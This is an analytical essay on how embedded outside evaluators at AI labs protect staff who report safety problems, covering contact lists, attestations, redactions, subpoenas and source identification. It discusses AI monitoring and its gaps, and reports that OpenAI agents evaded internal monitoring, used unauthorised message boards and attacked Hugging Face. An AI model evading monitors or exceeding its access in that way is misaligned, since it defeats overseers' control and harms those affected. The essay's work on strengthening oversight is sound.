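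What the evaluator learned in confidence is harder to pass on. Suppose the engineer who mentioned the skipped test trusted one evaluator, who is now leaving. If that evaluator names the engineer to their successor, one more person knows, and the engineer never agreed to that. If they don't, the successor can't ask the engineer whether the test has been skipped again. The departing evaluator could ask the engineer's permission to introduce the successor, but some engineers will refuse, and the evaluation will lose them as sources.

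Charnock and colleagues suggest a supplement that loses less, in which people from the evaluation organisation who don't work at the lab periodically review the findings. A reviewer with no personal ties to the monitoring team can ask why a serious gap is described as "minor" in a draft. But the reviewer has to see the evidence. At Anthropic, METR restricts which of its own people can see the embedded team's work, so a few colleagues who don't work at the lab would need access to it.

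The Segarra affair is a warning about this kind of review, because the person on site made the harsh finding and her seniors overruled it. If reviewers are themselves anxious to stay on good terms with the lab, perhaps because their organisation needs to be invited back, they will soften reports instead of correcting them. Keeping every draft and requiring anyone who weakens a finding to write down why would help later reviewers see how it was weakened.

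### When staff see the evaluator as police

An evaluation organisation could protect its evaluators' judgement by telling them to eat alone and communicate only in writing, but they would then learn very little. Beim observed that confrontation usually gets a regulator only the facts. An engineer who sees the evaluator as a police officer will answer exactly the question asked, perhaps after checking with a lawyer, and won't mention that the evaluator should have asked a different one.

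Evaluators can get this reputation without doing anything aggressive. If the lab disciplines someone because of a finding, staff may blame the evaluator, who had no say in the decision. Evaluators can reduce this risk by describing failures of systems and leaving individuals out where possible. "The release process allows a team to mark a test as done without attaching results" is more useful to the lab than the name of the person who did it, because it identifies something the lab can fix.

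Evaluators can do all of this and still be strict. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite's 1994 paper, *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*, studied inspections of Australian nursing homes. Compliance improved at homes where inspectors made their disapproval clear but treated staff with respect, and worsened where they treated staff as bad people. This suggests that evaluators can be blunt about a failure without treating the people involved as suspects. However, the study measured compliance rather than how much staff told the inspectors, and it tested a theory that Braithwaite himself had devised.

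Out of respect, evaluators can show a team the findings about its work before its managers see them, so that the engineers can correct mistakes and don't first hear the criticism from their boss. If the finding is that somebody marked a test as done when nobody had run it, the evaluator should secure a copy of the records before telling the team.

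## How an employee's remark becomes a published finding

Suppose an OpenAI engineer waiting for coffee tells an evaluator from Apollo Research, "That monitor was off for a week." Real rules would govern what happens next. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team working inside OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", and thezvi quotes the terms on what the team may publish.

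One of the claims Apollo has to test is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Part of the evidence is that the monitors flagged no attempts. If the engineer is right that a monitor was off for a week, the absence of flags during that week doesn't support the claim.

The remark has to get through several steps before the public can read about it.

| Step | What it protects | What OpenAI may learn about the source | How a true finding can disappear |
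|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the approved-contact list | Trade secrets, and staff who might break confidentiality rules by accident | The engineer's name, if they aren't on the list | The engineer backs out, or the evaluator doesn't pursue it |
| Looking for independent evidence | OpenAI and the public, against rumours | Which records the evaluator suddenly wants | The records are missing, out of scope or withheld |
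| Asking OpenAI to attest | OpenAI, against false claims | The claim itself | OpenAI declines, or agrees only to something vaguer |
| Reporting a refusal | Readers, who learn that there is a gap | Little that is new | The report can't say what the gap is |
| Redaction | Secrets, security and sometimes the source | Little that is new | The evidence goes, and the conclusion looks weak without it |

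### If the engineer isn't on the list

Apollo can suggest names for the list of approved contacts, but OpenAI chooses who is on it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If someone who isn't on the list approaches an evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, WXPR reports.

An engineer on the list at least knows that they have permission to talk. If an engineer who isn't on it makes a seven-word remark about a monitor, it's debatable whether that counts as a substantive conversation, but asking "Which monitor?" would probably start one. The evaluator should therefore stop and explain the rule, and the engineer may well answer "Forget I mentioned it." If the evaluator does ask OpenAI for permission, the request identifies the engineer as someone who wants to talk, before the evaluator knows whether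 the story is worth anything.

OpenAI has answered critics of the list by saying that assessors can ask for further contacts. That helps when OpenAI has overlooked someone, such as the only engineer who understands an old system, but not when an engineer would prefer OpenAI not to know that they have something to say. Apollo could reduce this problem by suggesting names early and in bulk. Asking on the first day for everyone who has been on call for a monitor in the past year wouldn't single anyone out, but adding one name in the ninth week would.

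Engineers on the list can be identified too. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that formal conversations have to go on record. A record can settle a later dispute over whether a conversation took place, but anyone at OpenAI who can read it will also see who met Apollo shortly before Apollo started asking about a monitor.

### Finding the outage in the records

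Apollo may publish something it first heard from an employee if it can confirm it independently. The remark is then a tip, and the finding is based on the records. This is better for both the employee and readers, because the employee may have misread a frozen dashboard or not known that a backup monitor was running.

An evaluator checking whether a monitor had an outage could start with the list of things it flagged. If the monitor normally raises 40 flags a day, a week with none can hardly be chance. But if it watches for something rare and averages one flag a week, about 37 per cent of weeks (1/e) will have none if flags arrive at random, so an empty week doesn't show that there was an outage. Flags are least useful for detecting outages in monitors that rarely raise them, and those may be the monitors watching for the worst behaviour. The evaluator would need other evidence, such as a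 daily count of the transcripts the monitor had processed or a history of changes to its settings.

Access to Slack would also help evaluators. When a monitor stops, somebody usually asks the team why the dashboard is flat. An evaluator who could read that message would have a dated record of the outage and might not need the engineer. None of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's Slack, so they depend more on individual employees, and the contact rules make it riskier for those employees to talk.

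The outage may also fall outside what Apollo can examine. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers agreed claims, specific models and specific evaluation periods. If the monitor was off in August and the period starts in September, Apollo may have no right to the records. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it could be unfavourable. That promise is useful but hard to check, because Apollo can't see what OpenAI is withholding. Charnock and colleagues sensibly suggest that developers and evaluators could leave clearly out-of-scope information out of published reports, as long as this doesn't obscure material safety concerns. A week without monitoring would probably be too important to leave out.

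### Asking OpenAI to confirm it

If Apollo can't establish from records that the monitor was off, it needs a formal attestation from OpenAI before it can publish. Apollo can make a records request broad enough to hide what prompted it, but it has to state the claim when it asks for an attestation. Someone at OpenAI will then have to ask the monitoring team whether the monitor was off, and the team will wonder who told Apollo.

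OpenAI has a reason to want this rule, because without it an evaluator could publish office gossip with the authority of an inside investigation, and OpenAI might have to release confidential information to refute it. In a passage thezvi quotes, OpenAI states that it developed its protocols with input from the assessors. But the rule lets the company under assessment decide whether evaluators can use accounts from its own staff. According to thezvi, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October all argue that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

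OpenAI could also attest to something weaker than what the engineer said. "Off for a week" might become "one monitor had reduced coverage during maintenance", which could be literally true. Apollo could call the wording unsatisfactory, but if the attestation were its only permitted basis for the finding, it presumably couldn't add that the monitor had been off.

If OpenAI declines altogether, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. It might write either of these:

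> OpenAI declined to attest to one matter that we learned about from staff.

> OpenAI declined to attest to whether a monitor ran throughout October, so we can't rule out unflagged attempts at subversion that month.

The longer version is far more useful, but it comes close to revealing the fact Apollo isn't allowed to publish, so OpenAI could object to it. Readers of the shorter version can't tell whether the dispute concerns a week without monitoring or somebody's job title. They also can't tell why OpenAI declined. The engineer may have been wrong, OpenAI may have been unable to check, or the remark may have been true and embarrassing.

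Totals would make refusals easier to interpret. Readers will view a refusal differently if OpenAI granted eight of nine requests than if it granted only two. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises something similar for access. It will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating one part of one model's training as the whole assignment. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw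 as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Infobae notes that neither side identified a specific request OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't judge who is right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

If Meinke's description is accurate, a monitor that watches models in everyday internal use could be entirely out of scope. The research group Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo has a right to complain, but complaining uses up goodwill it may need for its next request.

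### What redaction removes

Suppose instead that Apollo finds clear records of the outage. Apollo writes in its draft that the monitor covering coding agents didn't run from 6 to 12 October because a team had switched it off to save computing power. If OpenAI asks Apollo to remove the details as confidential, the published sentence might be "We found an interruption in monitoring." Readers would know that an interruption occurred but couldn't tell whether it was serious.

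Some of these cuts would be reasonable. A description of how to switch off a monitor could help an attacker. Redaction can also protect the engineer, because the dates and the monitor's name narrow down who could have known. An evaluator might want to remove those details even if OpenAI didn't ask.

The ban on redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable is hard to enforce. Almost everything about an internal monitor is confidential, so a lab can nearly always give another reason. One test is whether the lab would publish the same kind of detail if it were flattering. If a lab advertises that its monitors ran 99.9 per cent of the time, it can't plausibly call it a trade secret when a week's outage cuts the year's figure to about 98 per cent.

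Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. CNA reports that METR and Redwood, which tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, couldn't disclose the company's redactions on their own but expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Publication may also have to wait. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "responsible disclosure periods" among its protocols. In computer security, such a period gives the owner of a flawed system time to fix it before the details are published. Waiting makes more sense if the monitor could still fail in the same way than if the cause is gone. Someone should also check the repair. After the summer test, OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published.

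### Who controls the wording

A redaction right lets a lab remove information from a report. Whoever has editorial control decides whether the report calls a week without monitoring "serious" or "minor", and whether it appears in the summary or on page 40.

In September Amodei said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control" by the lab. A lab could respect that right and still redact supporting detail. A few days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters reported that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

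Anthropic responded to that account by saying it had made clear, in its current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, that they control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. OpenAI responded that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

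Under Anthropic's policy, a new evaluator must earn the right to publish freely from the company it is assessing, which gives it a reason to go easy on the company in its first report. Under OpenAI's policy, much depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters also saw a contract showing that labs' existing terms with some evaluators can bar them from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Such a clause comes close to a veto if the lab defines "confidential" broadly enough.

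Charnock and colleagues mention a blunter option for protecting developers, an exit clause that would let a lab withdraw before the evaluator publishes its report. If a lab withdrew, the report would go unpublished, including any mention of the outage.

Labs can also influence the wording without a contractual right to do so. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said they removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redacted non-public information. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes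 at a cost". Even if nobody at the lab asks for a change, an evaluator worried about future access might write that a monitor "experienced a seven-day interruption" when the engineer had said it was off.

### If another assessor had heard the remark

OpenAI has told NPR that all its assessors can publish their findings after it redacts confidential information. Their other terms differ. A dash in the table means that neither thezvi nor WXPR gives that term.

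| Assessor | What it will publish | What OpenAI can keep out | What the assessor may say about that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | One report on training incentives, and one on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability | Confidential information, including evidence, and staff accounts that Apollo can't establish and OpenAI won't confirm | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions |
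| Transluce | A final report | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI declined |
| METR | Its findings | Confidential information | — |
| Goodfire | Lessons and findings as the work progresses | Confidential information | — |

If the monitor was watching a model that OpenAI has never released, Transluce couldn't publish a result about it even with perfect evidence. But its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors would learn of the outage from Transluce even though the public would not. Apollo might be able to tell the public something, perhaps only that it had found an interruption.

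Goodfire's main readers are OpenAI's researchers, so an engineer who told Goodfire about a faulty monitor might get it fixed quickly, but the remark might never be published. METR could use the remark if the monitor covered the large training run METR is studying, because it has access to that run's monitoring records.

An engineer can't be expected to know which of these rules applies to the person next to them at the coffee machine, so evaluators should explain what they can publish and how they intend to use people's names.

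### Taking a concern higher

If a monitor is switched off now, a published report may come too late. Charnock and colleagues list four options for escalating findings: no formal procedure, a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body such as the board, and a government body. They recommend that each lab make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to findings, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They also want labs, as embedded assessments mature, to have particularly serious or unresolved concerns escalated to a government body if the lab's own governance has failed to deal with them.

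The public isn't on their escalation list. They treat publication separately and recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, which would include any recommendations the lab hasn't yet addressed. An evaluator who wanted to warn the public between reports would need terms that allowed it.

Each option affects the engineer differently. The senior employee may get the monitor running within the hour, but might also be the engineer's boss or the person who approved switching it off. A board committee is further from the team and can pressure executives, but may take weeks to act. Government officials may have legal powers, but might ask for evidence that only the engineer can supply.

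Transluce has published how it escalates disagreements with OpenAI about access, redactions and other conditions. It goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. Every step is within OpenAI's governance, so the process depends on the committee being willing to overrule the company.

Apollo's attestation rule, as thezvi quotes it, restricts what Apollo may publish but doesn't obviously prevent it from telling OpenAI's leaders what it has heard. So a remark too poorly supported to publish could still lead OpenAI to switch a monitor back on, although readers of Apollo's report might never learn that the monitor had been off.

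### When to break a confidence

Suppose the engineer had instead said "That monitor is off" while hundreds of AI agents were running, some with internet access, and asked the evaluator to keep it quiet. The danger is plausible, since OpenAI's agents evaded its internal monitoring before they broke into Hugging Face. The evaluator should tell the senior safety employee that day, despite the engineer's request.

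An evaluator should break an employee's confidence when the harm could be grave and waiting for other evidence could let it happen. If a monitoring outage ended last month, the evaluator has time to look for records without involving the engineer who mentioned it, however serious the outage was. If the on-call engineer is already repairing the monitor, the evaluator has no reason to break the confidence. The evidence needed depends on what the evaluator asks for. A plausible remark is enough to justify checking whether a monitor is running, since that takes a few minutes, but accusing someone of switching it off to hide something needs much better evidence.

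Even in an emergency, the evaluator usually has to pass on only the fact, not the name of the engineer who mentioned it. A message such as "Please check that the monitor on the coding agents is running" may be enough. Colleagues might still guess who spoke, so the evaluator should warn the engineer first if there is time. The engineer may then choose to report the outage themselves, which will probably look better than if someone else does.

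Staff need to know about this exception before they speak, because afterwards they can no longer decide whether to accept it. Announcing it will scare off some of the people with the gravest information, but an evaluator can keep it secret only until they first use it. After that, everyone in the office knows that the evaluator's promises have hidden exceptions, but not how many. If the evaluator announced the exception at the start, the engineer has less reason to feel betrayed, and colleagues can still rely on the rest of the promise. Some people may even speak because of the exception, since they want somebody to act but would rather not raise the alarm themselves.

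The exception also has to be narrow enough for staff to predict when it will apply. "People could get badly hurt, or the company is losing control of its agents right now" is much clearer than "serious concerns", which could cover most of what a safety evaluator hears. The law may add other exceptions. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may learn things they are obliged to report, depending on the law and on their role. An evaluation organisation should take legal advice on this before its staff make any promises.

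Apollo's evaluators need to announce one more exception, unrelated to grave risk. If an engineer isn't on the approved-contact list, they can't promise that OpenAI won't hear about a substantive conversation with that engineer. It is late to bring this up once the engineer has mentioned the monitor. OpenAI could tell all its staff whether they are on the list, and Apollo could explain the rule in the email that introduces its team.

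## How information can be used against the people who shared it

An engineer who tells an evaluator about a flaw can be harmed even if the evaluator keeps every promise. The lab may work out who spoke, or a court may order the evaluator to hand over notes. Somebody may use the information for a purpose the engineer never agreed to, or the evaluator may carry it into a new job. Little of this has yet happened with embedded evaluators at AI labs, so most well-documented cases come from elsewhere.

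### The lab works out who talked

Suppose eight engineers know that a monitor missed a week of agent activity, and the evaluator suddenly asks the lab for that week's records. Three of them, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are on the approved-contact list. The lab's meeting logs show that, of the three, only Ana met the evaluator that week.

With nothing else to go on, the lab would put the chance that Ana is the source at one in eight, or 12.5 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the way to revise that figure. For each person, multiply the chance that they were the source by the chance of seeing this log if they were, then divide by the sum of those products for all eight:

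P(Ana | log) = P(log | Ana) × P(Ana) ÷ Σ P(log | person) × P(person)

The lab can't do this without making some assumptions. Here are four, with invented numbers:

- Exactly one of the eight told the evaluator.
- Each approved contact is ten times as likely to have done so as each of the other five, who would have had to break a rule.
- In any week, each approved contact has a 20 per cent chance of meeting the evaluator about something unrelated, whatever the others do.
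- If an approved contact is the source, there is a 90 per cent chance that the log shows them meeting the evaluator that week.

The contact list alone raises the probability that Ana is the source to 10 in 35, or 29 per cent. If she is the source, the chance of this log is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576, because she would probably appear in it and Ben and Chloe probably wouldn't. If Ben is the source, the chance is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016, because he is missing from the log, Ana had a meeting about something else and Chloe had no meeting. The chance is the same if Chloe is the source. If one of the other five talked, Ana's meeting is a coincidence, and the chance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128.

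The lab multiplies these figures by ten for approved contacts and leaves the rest unchanged. This gives 5.76 for Ana, 0.16 each for Ben and Chloe, and a combined 0.64 for the other five. Ana's share of the total is 86 per cent, which the lab has worked out without reading the evaluator's notes.

| What the lab assumes | Chance that Ana is the source |
|---|---|
| All eight are equally likely | 12.5% |
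| Approved contacts are ten times as likely to talk | 29% |
| The same, after seeing the log | 86% |
| After seeing the log, if there was beforehand an even chance that nobody had talked | 51% |
| After seeing the log, if a source on the list would have only a 5% chance of appearing in it | 8% |

Even if all four assumptions are right, there is a one in seven chance that Ana is innocent, and the assumptions may well be wrong. The evaluator could have found the gap in the records without anyone's help. If that was as likely as not, the chance that Ana was the source falls to 51 per cent. The assumption about the log matters even more, because a source who knows that the lab logs meetings may prefer to talk by the coffee machine. If a source on the list would appear in the log only 5 per cent of the time, Ana's open meeting counts in her favour, and Ben and Chloe become the main suspects, at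 38 per cent each. An investigator who hasn't considered this will continue to suspect Ana.

Ana can't easily clear herself. The evaluator could tell the lab that she wasn't the source, but would then have to do the same for every other innocent suspect, and the first refusal to answer would reveal who the source was. So a careful evaluator neither confirms nor denies anything, and Ana stays under suspicion.

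The longer an evaluator stays, the more chances the lab has to narrow down who the evaluator's source is. If only Ana and one colleague knew about both this gap and another that came up in the spring, anyone who assumes a single source can rule out everyone else.

#### Six printouts and a podcast

The FBI used a similar calculation to identify Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), in 2017. She had mailed a classified report on Russian hacking to the news site The Intercept, which showed a copy to the NSA to verify it. Creases in the copy suggested somebody had printed the report and carried it out. According to the FBI's affidavit, an audit found that six people had printed it, and only Winner's work computer showed email contact with The Intercept.

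Those emails had nothing to do with the leak, since Winner had apparently only asked for the transcript of a podcast. She was in fact the source, admitted it to the FBI and was sentenced to five years and three months, but the same evidence could have pointed to an innocent colleague who had sent similar emails. Talking to an evaluator whom the employer has invited in isn't a crime, as leaking classified documents is, so Winner's sentence is no guide to what lab staff risk, but they could be identified in the same way. The journalists exposed her by checking the document with the organisation it came from, and evaluators often have to make the same kind of check.

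OpenAI has the information needed for such a calculation, since it selects the employees UA.News describes as authorised to speak to Apollo, and formal conversations go on record. But there is no public evidence that any lab has used contact lists or meeting logs to find an embedded evaluator's source. OpenAI has, however, investigated suspected leaks and dismissed people afterwards. In 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive.

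Before OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October 2026, its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal story. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* notes that the three deny being the source of a press report on OpenAI's new model designs.

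#### When a lab has good reason to look

A lab has to be able to investigate leaks. The designs of its models may decide who wins a very expensive race, and a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments as well as competitors. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though that includes suppliers and contractors of every kind, not just reviewers. A lab that couldn't trace a stolen file would also be foolish to give evaluators much access, so evaluators have an interest in leak investigations that work.

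Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that OpenAI, in its statement on the dismissals, said it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust" and promised to remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes. Both policies seem reasonable, but the same logs can show who sent a design to a rival and who told an evaluator about a broken monitor. One conversation may also contain both a trade secret and a safety concern.

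The risk to staff depends heavily on what the lab is looking for when it opens the logs. In 2016, Barclays received anonymous letters criticising a senior recruit. The bank's chief executive, Jes Staley, thought they were an unfair personal attack and had its security team try to identify the author. The team got some help from an American law enforcement agency but never identified the writer. British regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018, even though he had sincerely believed he was protecting a colleague. Staley was subject to banking rules that regulators could enforce, but an AI lab executive who tries to identify an evaluator's source may face no comparable rules or regulator.

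### A court or an agency demands the notes

If an evaluator's notes name the engineer who spoke, anyone who obtains the notes can identify them. After an incident, an investigator or an injured party may learn from a published report that outside evaluators examined the system, and demand the evaluators' records. The evaluation organisation can ask a court to refuse or narrow the demand, but neither its confidentiality agreement with the lab nor a promise to the engineer will defeat a valid subpoena. If the court enforces the demand, the other side's lawyers can read what the engineer said and call the engineer as a witness.

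#### The Capital One report

In 2019 a hacker took the personal data of about 106 million people from Capital One. The bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate and report to the lawyers. When customers sued and asked for the report, Capital One argued that American law protected it because it had been made to prepare for litigation.

In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report, and a district judge upheld the order a month later. Mandiant already had a contract to do this sort of work for the bank, and the judges weren't persuaded that its report would have been substantially different if nobody had threatened to sue. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

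An embedded evaluator's records would be even harder to protect on this ground, because the work is meant to find out whether the lab is safe, regardless of any lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues add that a lab's own board minutes and incident reports may become open to compelled disclosure once it shares them with an evaluator. They also point out that a voluntary system puts labs that invite evaluators in at a disadvantage to labs that turn them away, because the evaluator's work creates records that others can use against the lab.

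#### The Boston College tapes

The Capital One order concerned a report about computer systems. Boston College's recordings were much more dangerous because the people in them talked about crimes.

Between 2001 and 2006, Boston College's Belfast Project interviewed former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and of loyalist paramilitary groups about the conflict in Northern Ireland. The college kept the recordings in its library. Interviewees signed agreements promising that, while they were alive, nobody would see the material without their consent. The project director's contract with the college limited confidentiality to what American law allowed, but the interviewees' agreements did not mention that limit.

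A book published in 2010 drew on interviews with two men who had since died, so the authorities now knew what sort of material the archive held. In 2011 the American government, at Britain's request under a treaty on criminal investigations, subpoenaed recordings related to the IRA's 1972 abduction and murder of Jean McConville, a widowed mother of ten. The college and the researchers fought the subpoenas separately. In 2012 an appeals court rejected the researchers' case, partly because the Supreme Court had long ago refused to exempt journalists from giving evidence to grand juries and academics had no stronger claim. In 2013 the same court cut the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11.

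Prosecutors then charged Ivor Bell, a veteran republican, over the murder, relying on an interview they said was his. In 2019 a Belfast judge ruled the recording unreliable and excluded it, partly because a man who expects his words to stay secret until he dies is free to exaggerate and lie. The jury cleared him, five years after he was charged.

This case concerned a murder, unlike most disputes that would involve AI engineers, and a judge in an ordinary civil case would probably give confidentiality more weight. But the interviewers believed the promise of confidentiality they passed on. Going to court reduced how much was disclosed, but the promise was still broken, and someone who had read only their own agreement couldn't have known how weak that promise was.

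#### The 2026 investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites Axios's report that subpoenas to third-party organisations would follow. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that the 50-page demands cover security failures, safeguards, privacy and promotional material, and that the agency has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

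None of these reports names an evaluation organisation among the recipients. METR and Redwood would be obvious candidates, though, because they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers about the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can act against companies for deceiving the public, so it may well want to know what staff knew while their employer advertised its safeguards. Suppose a lab claims that it monitors all its agents, and an engineer has told an evaluator that one monitor never worked, hoping to get it fixed. If the FTC obtains the note of that conversation, it can use it as evidence that the company knew its claim was false, and the engineer may have to testify against their employer.

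The FTC might not need to approach the evaluators to get their notes. If an evaluator keeps notes on a device the lab owns, the lab may have possession of them, and a demand addressed to the lab could cover them. The agency generally has to keep what it collects confidential, but it can give the material to Congress, and a congressional committee can publish it.

Congress has so far put its questions to OpenAI. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that on 9 September Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman a six-page letter that cited METR and Redwood's report and demanded documents by 1 October. House members had asked for internal incident logs by 24 August and received only some of them a week later, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Hawley also complained that OpenAI had redacted important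 details about the main model in the attack. If OpenAI won't supply what a committee wants, the committee has good reason to ask the people who saw the unredacted version.

Lawsuits could also expose what employees told evaluators, because both sides can demand records from outsiders. OpenAI used this power against several nonprofits in 2025, as Transformer's *A deal not worth making* mentions. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, the same week the company announced its four assessors, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. To defend itself, OpenAI could in principle ask an evaluation organisation for interview notes that supported its case, and those notes could reveal which employees had said what. There is no sign that it has tried.

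### Safety information serves another purpose

An engineer may be happy for an evaluator to use a remark to judge whether a monitor works, but object if someone else uses it to decide a promotion or choose a hacking target. This can happen without the evaluator breaking a promise, as long as someone with another aim can see the same information.

The best-known accusation of this kind concerns the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and paid them. Iraq was hiding material, so by 1996 UNSCOM had begun to intercept the radio traffic of the units it suspected of moving that material. Some of those units also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings would have been useful to any government that wanted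 to overthrow him.

In January 1999 American officials admitted part of what followed. Speaking mostly anonymously, they acknowledged that the United States had supplied people and equipment for the eavesdropping and had learned useful things from it. They presented this as help UNSCOM had asked for. Scott Ritter, an inspector who had helped run the operation and had resigned in 1998, said the Americans had taken it over for their own ends.

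Other parts remain in dispute. In March 1999 The Washington Post, relying largely on unnamed officials, reported that American intelligence had also hidden its own listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to spy on Iraq's military. Richard Butler, who then led UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for anyone. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use inspections for their own purposes, including tracking Saddam Hussein's movements. People also disagree about whether the inspectors' work helped choose targets for the American and British bombing of December 1998.

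Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, often as an excuse for obstructing them, and now many other people believed it. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and UNSCOM never returned. When inspections resumed in 2002, a new body ran them with staff paid by the UN, and its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to the inspectors.

Nobody has produced evidence that an AI evaluator has passed a lab's information to an intelligence agency. A milder, lawful kind of reuse has already happened. Hawley used the report on the Hugging Face attack to support a much broader inquiry than the investigators had agreed to, and accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving. MeriTalk points out that the investigators had not determined when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour.

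The report stated that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, which several OpenAI researchers had mentioned in interviews. The researchers were helping to explain how the agents behaved, but anyone trying to establish what OpenAI knew before July could use the same remark as a lead. A senator is entitled to use a published report, and the public may gain from it. But staff who agree to discuss an AI agent's behaviour should realise that others may later read their answers as evidence about their employer's behaviour.

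People may also be tempted to trade on what staff say. Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing in October, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable. A casual remark that a new model has failed its safety tests could be worth a great deal to an investor. If someone traded on it, the authorities would want to know where it came from, and the engineer who made it would have to explain it to them. No such case is known.

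### The evaluator changes jobs

An evaluator who changes jobs takes along what Charnock and colleagues call tacit knowledge, which is easy to carry and hard to trace. Examples include how a lab's engineers approach a security problem and how they get better performance out of an agent.

A serious case of this occurred in accounting. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects a sample of each big firm's audits. In 2015 one of its inspectors joined KPMG and brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. People still at the board later gave KPMG more lists of planned inspections, and some of the firm's senior staff had the work on those audits reviewed and improved before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams.

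The Capital One breach is weak evidence about the risk from reviewers. Homewood and colleagues use it as an example, writing that an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to break into Capital One. That doesn't match the case American prosecutors made. They convicted Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer who had left the company years earlier and had built a tool to scan for badly configured accounts.

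People move between evaluation organisations and labs. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, respectively, when they led the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and both later joined OpenAI. There is no public case of an embedded evaluator taking a lab's confidential information to a new employer, though there has been little time for one to occur. Cooling-off periods would delay such moves, but California, where both labs are based, voids most agreements that restrict where people can work, so a cooling-off clause in a private contract may not be enforceable.

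The risk to the engineer depends on where the evaluator goes next. An evaluator who joins a regulator may repeat nothing the engineer said but will know which records to demand, and colleagues who see the demand may guess who first described those records. If the evaluator joins a competitor and it adopts a method the engineer once explained to them, the lab may conclude that there was a leak and look first at people who understood the method and had met the evaluator. The engineer had permission for the conversation but may struggle, a year later, to show what they did and didn't say.

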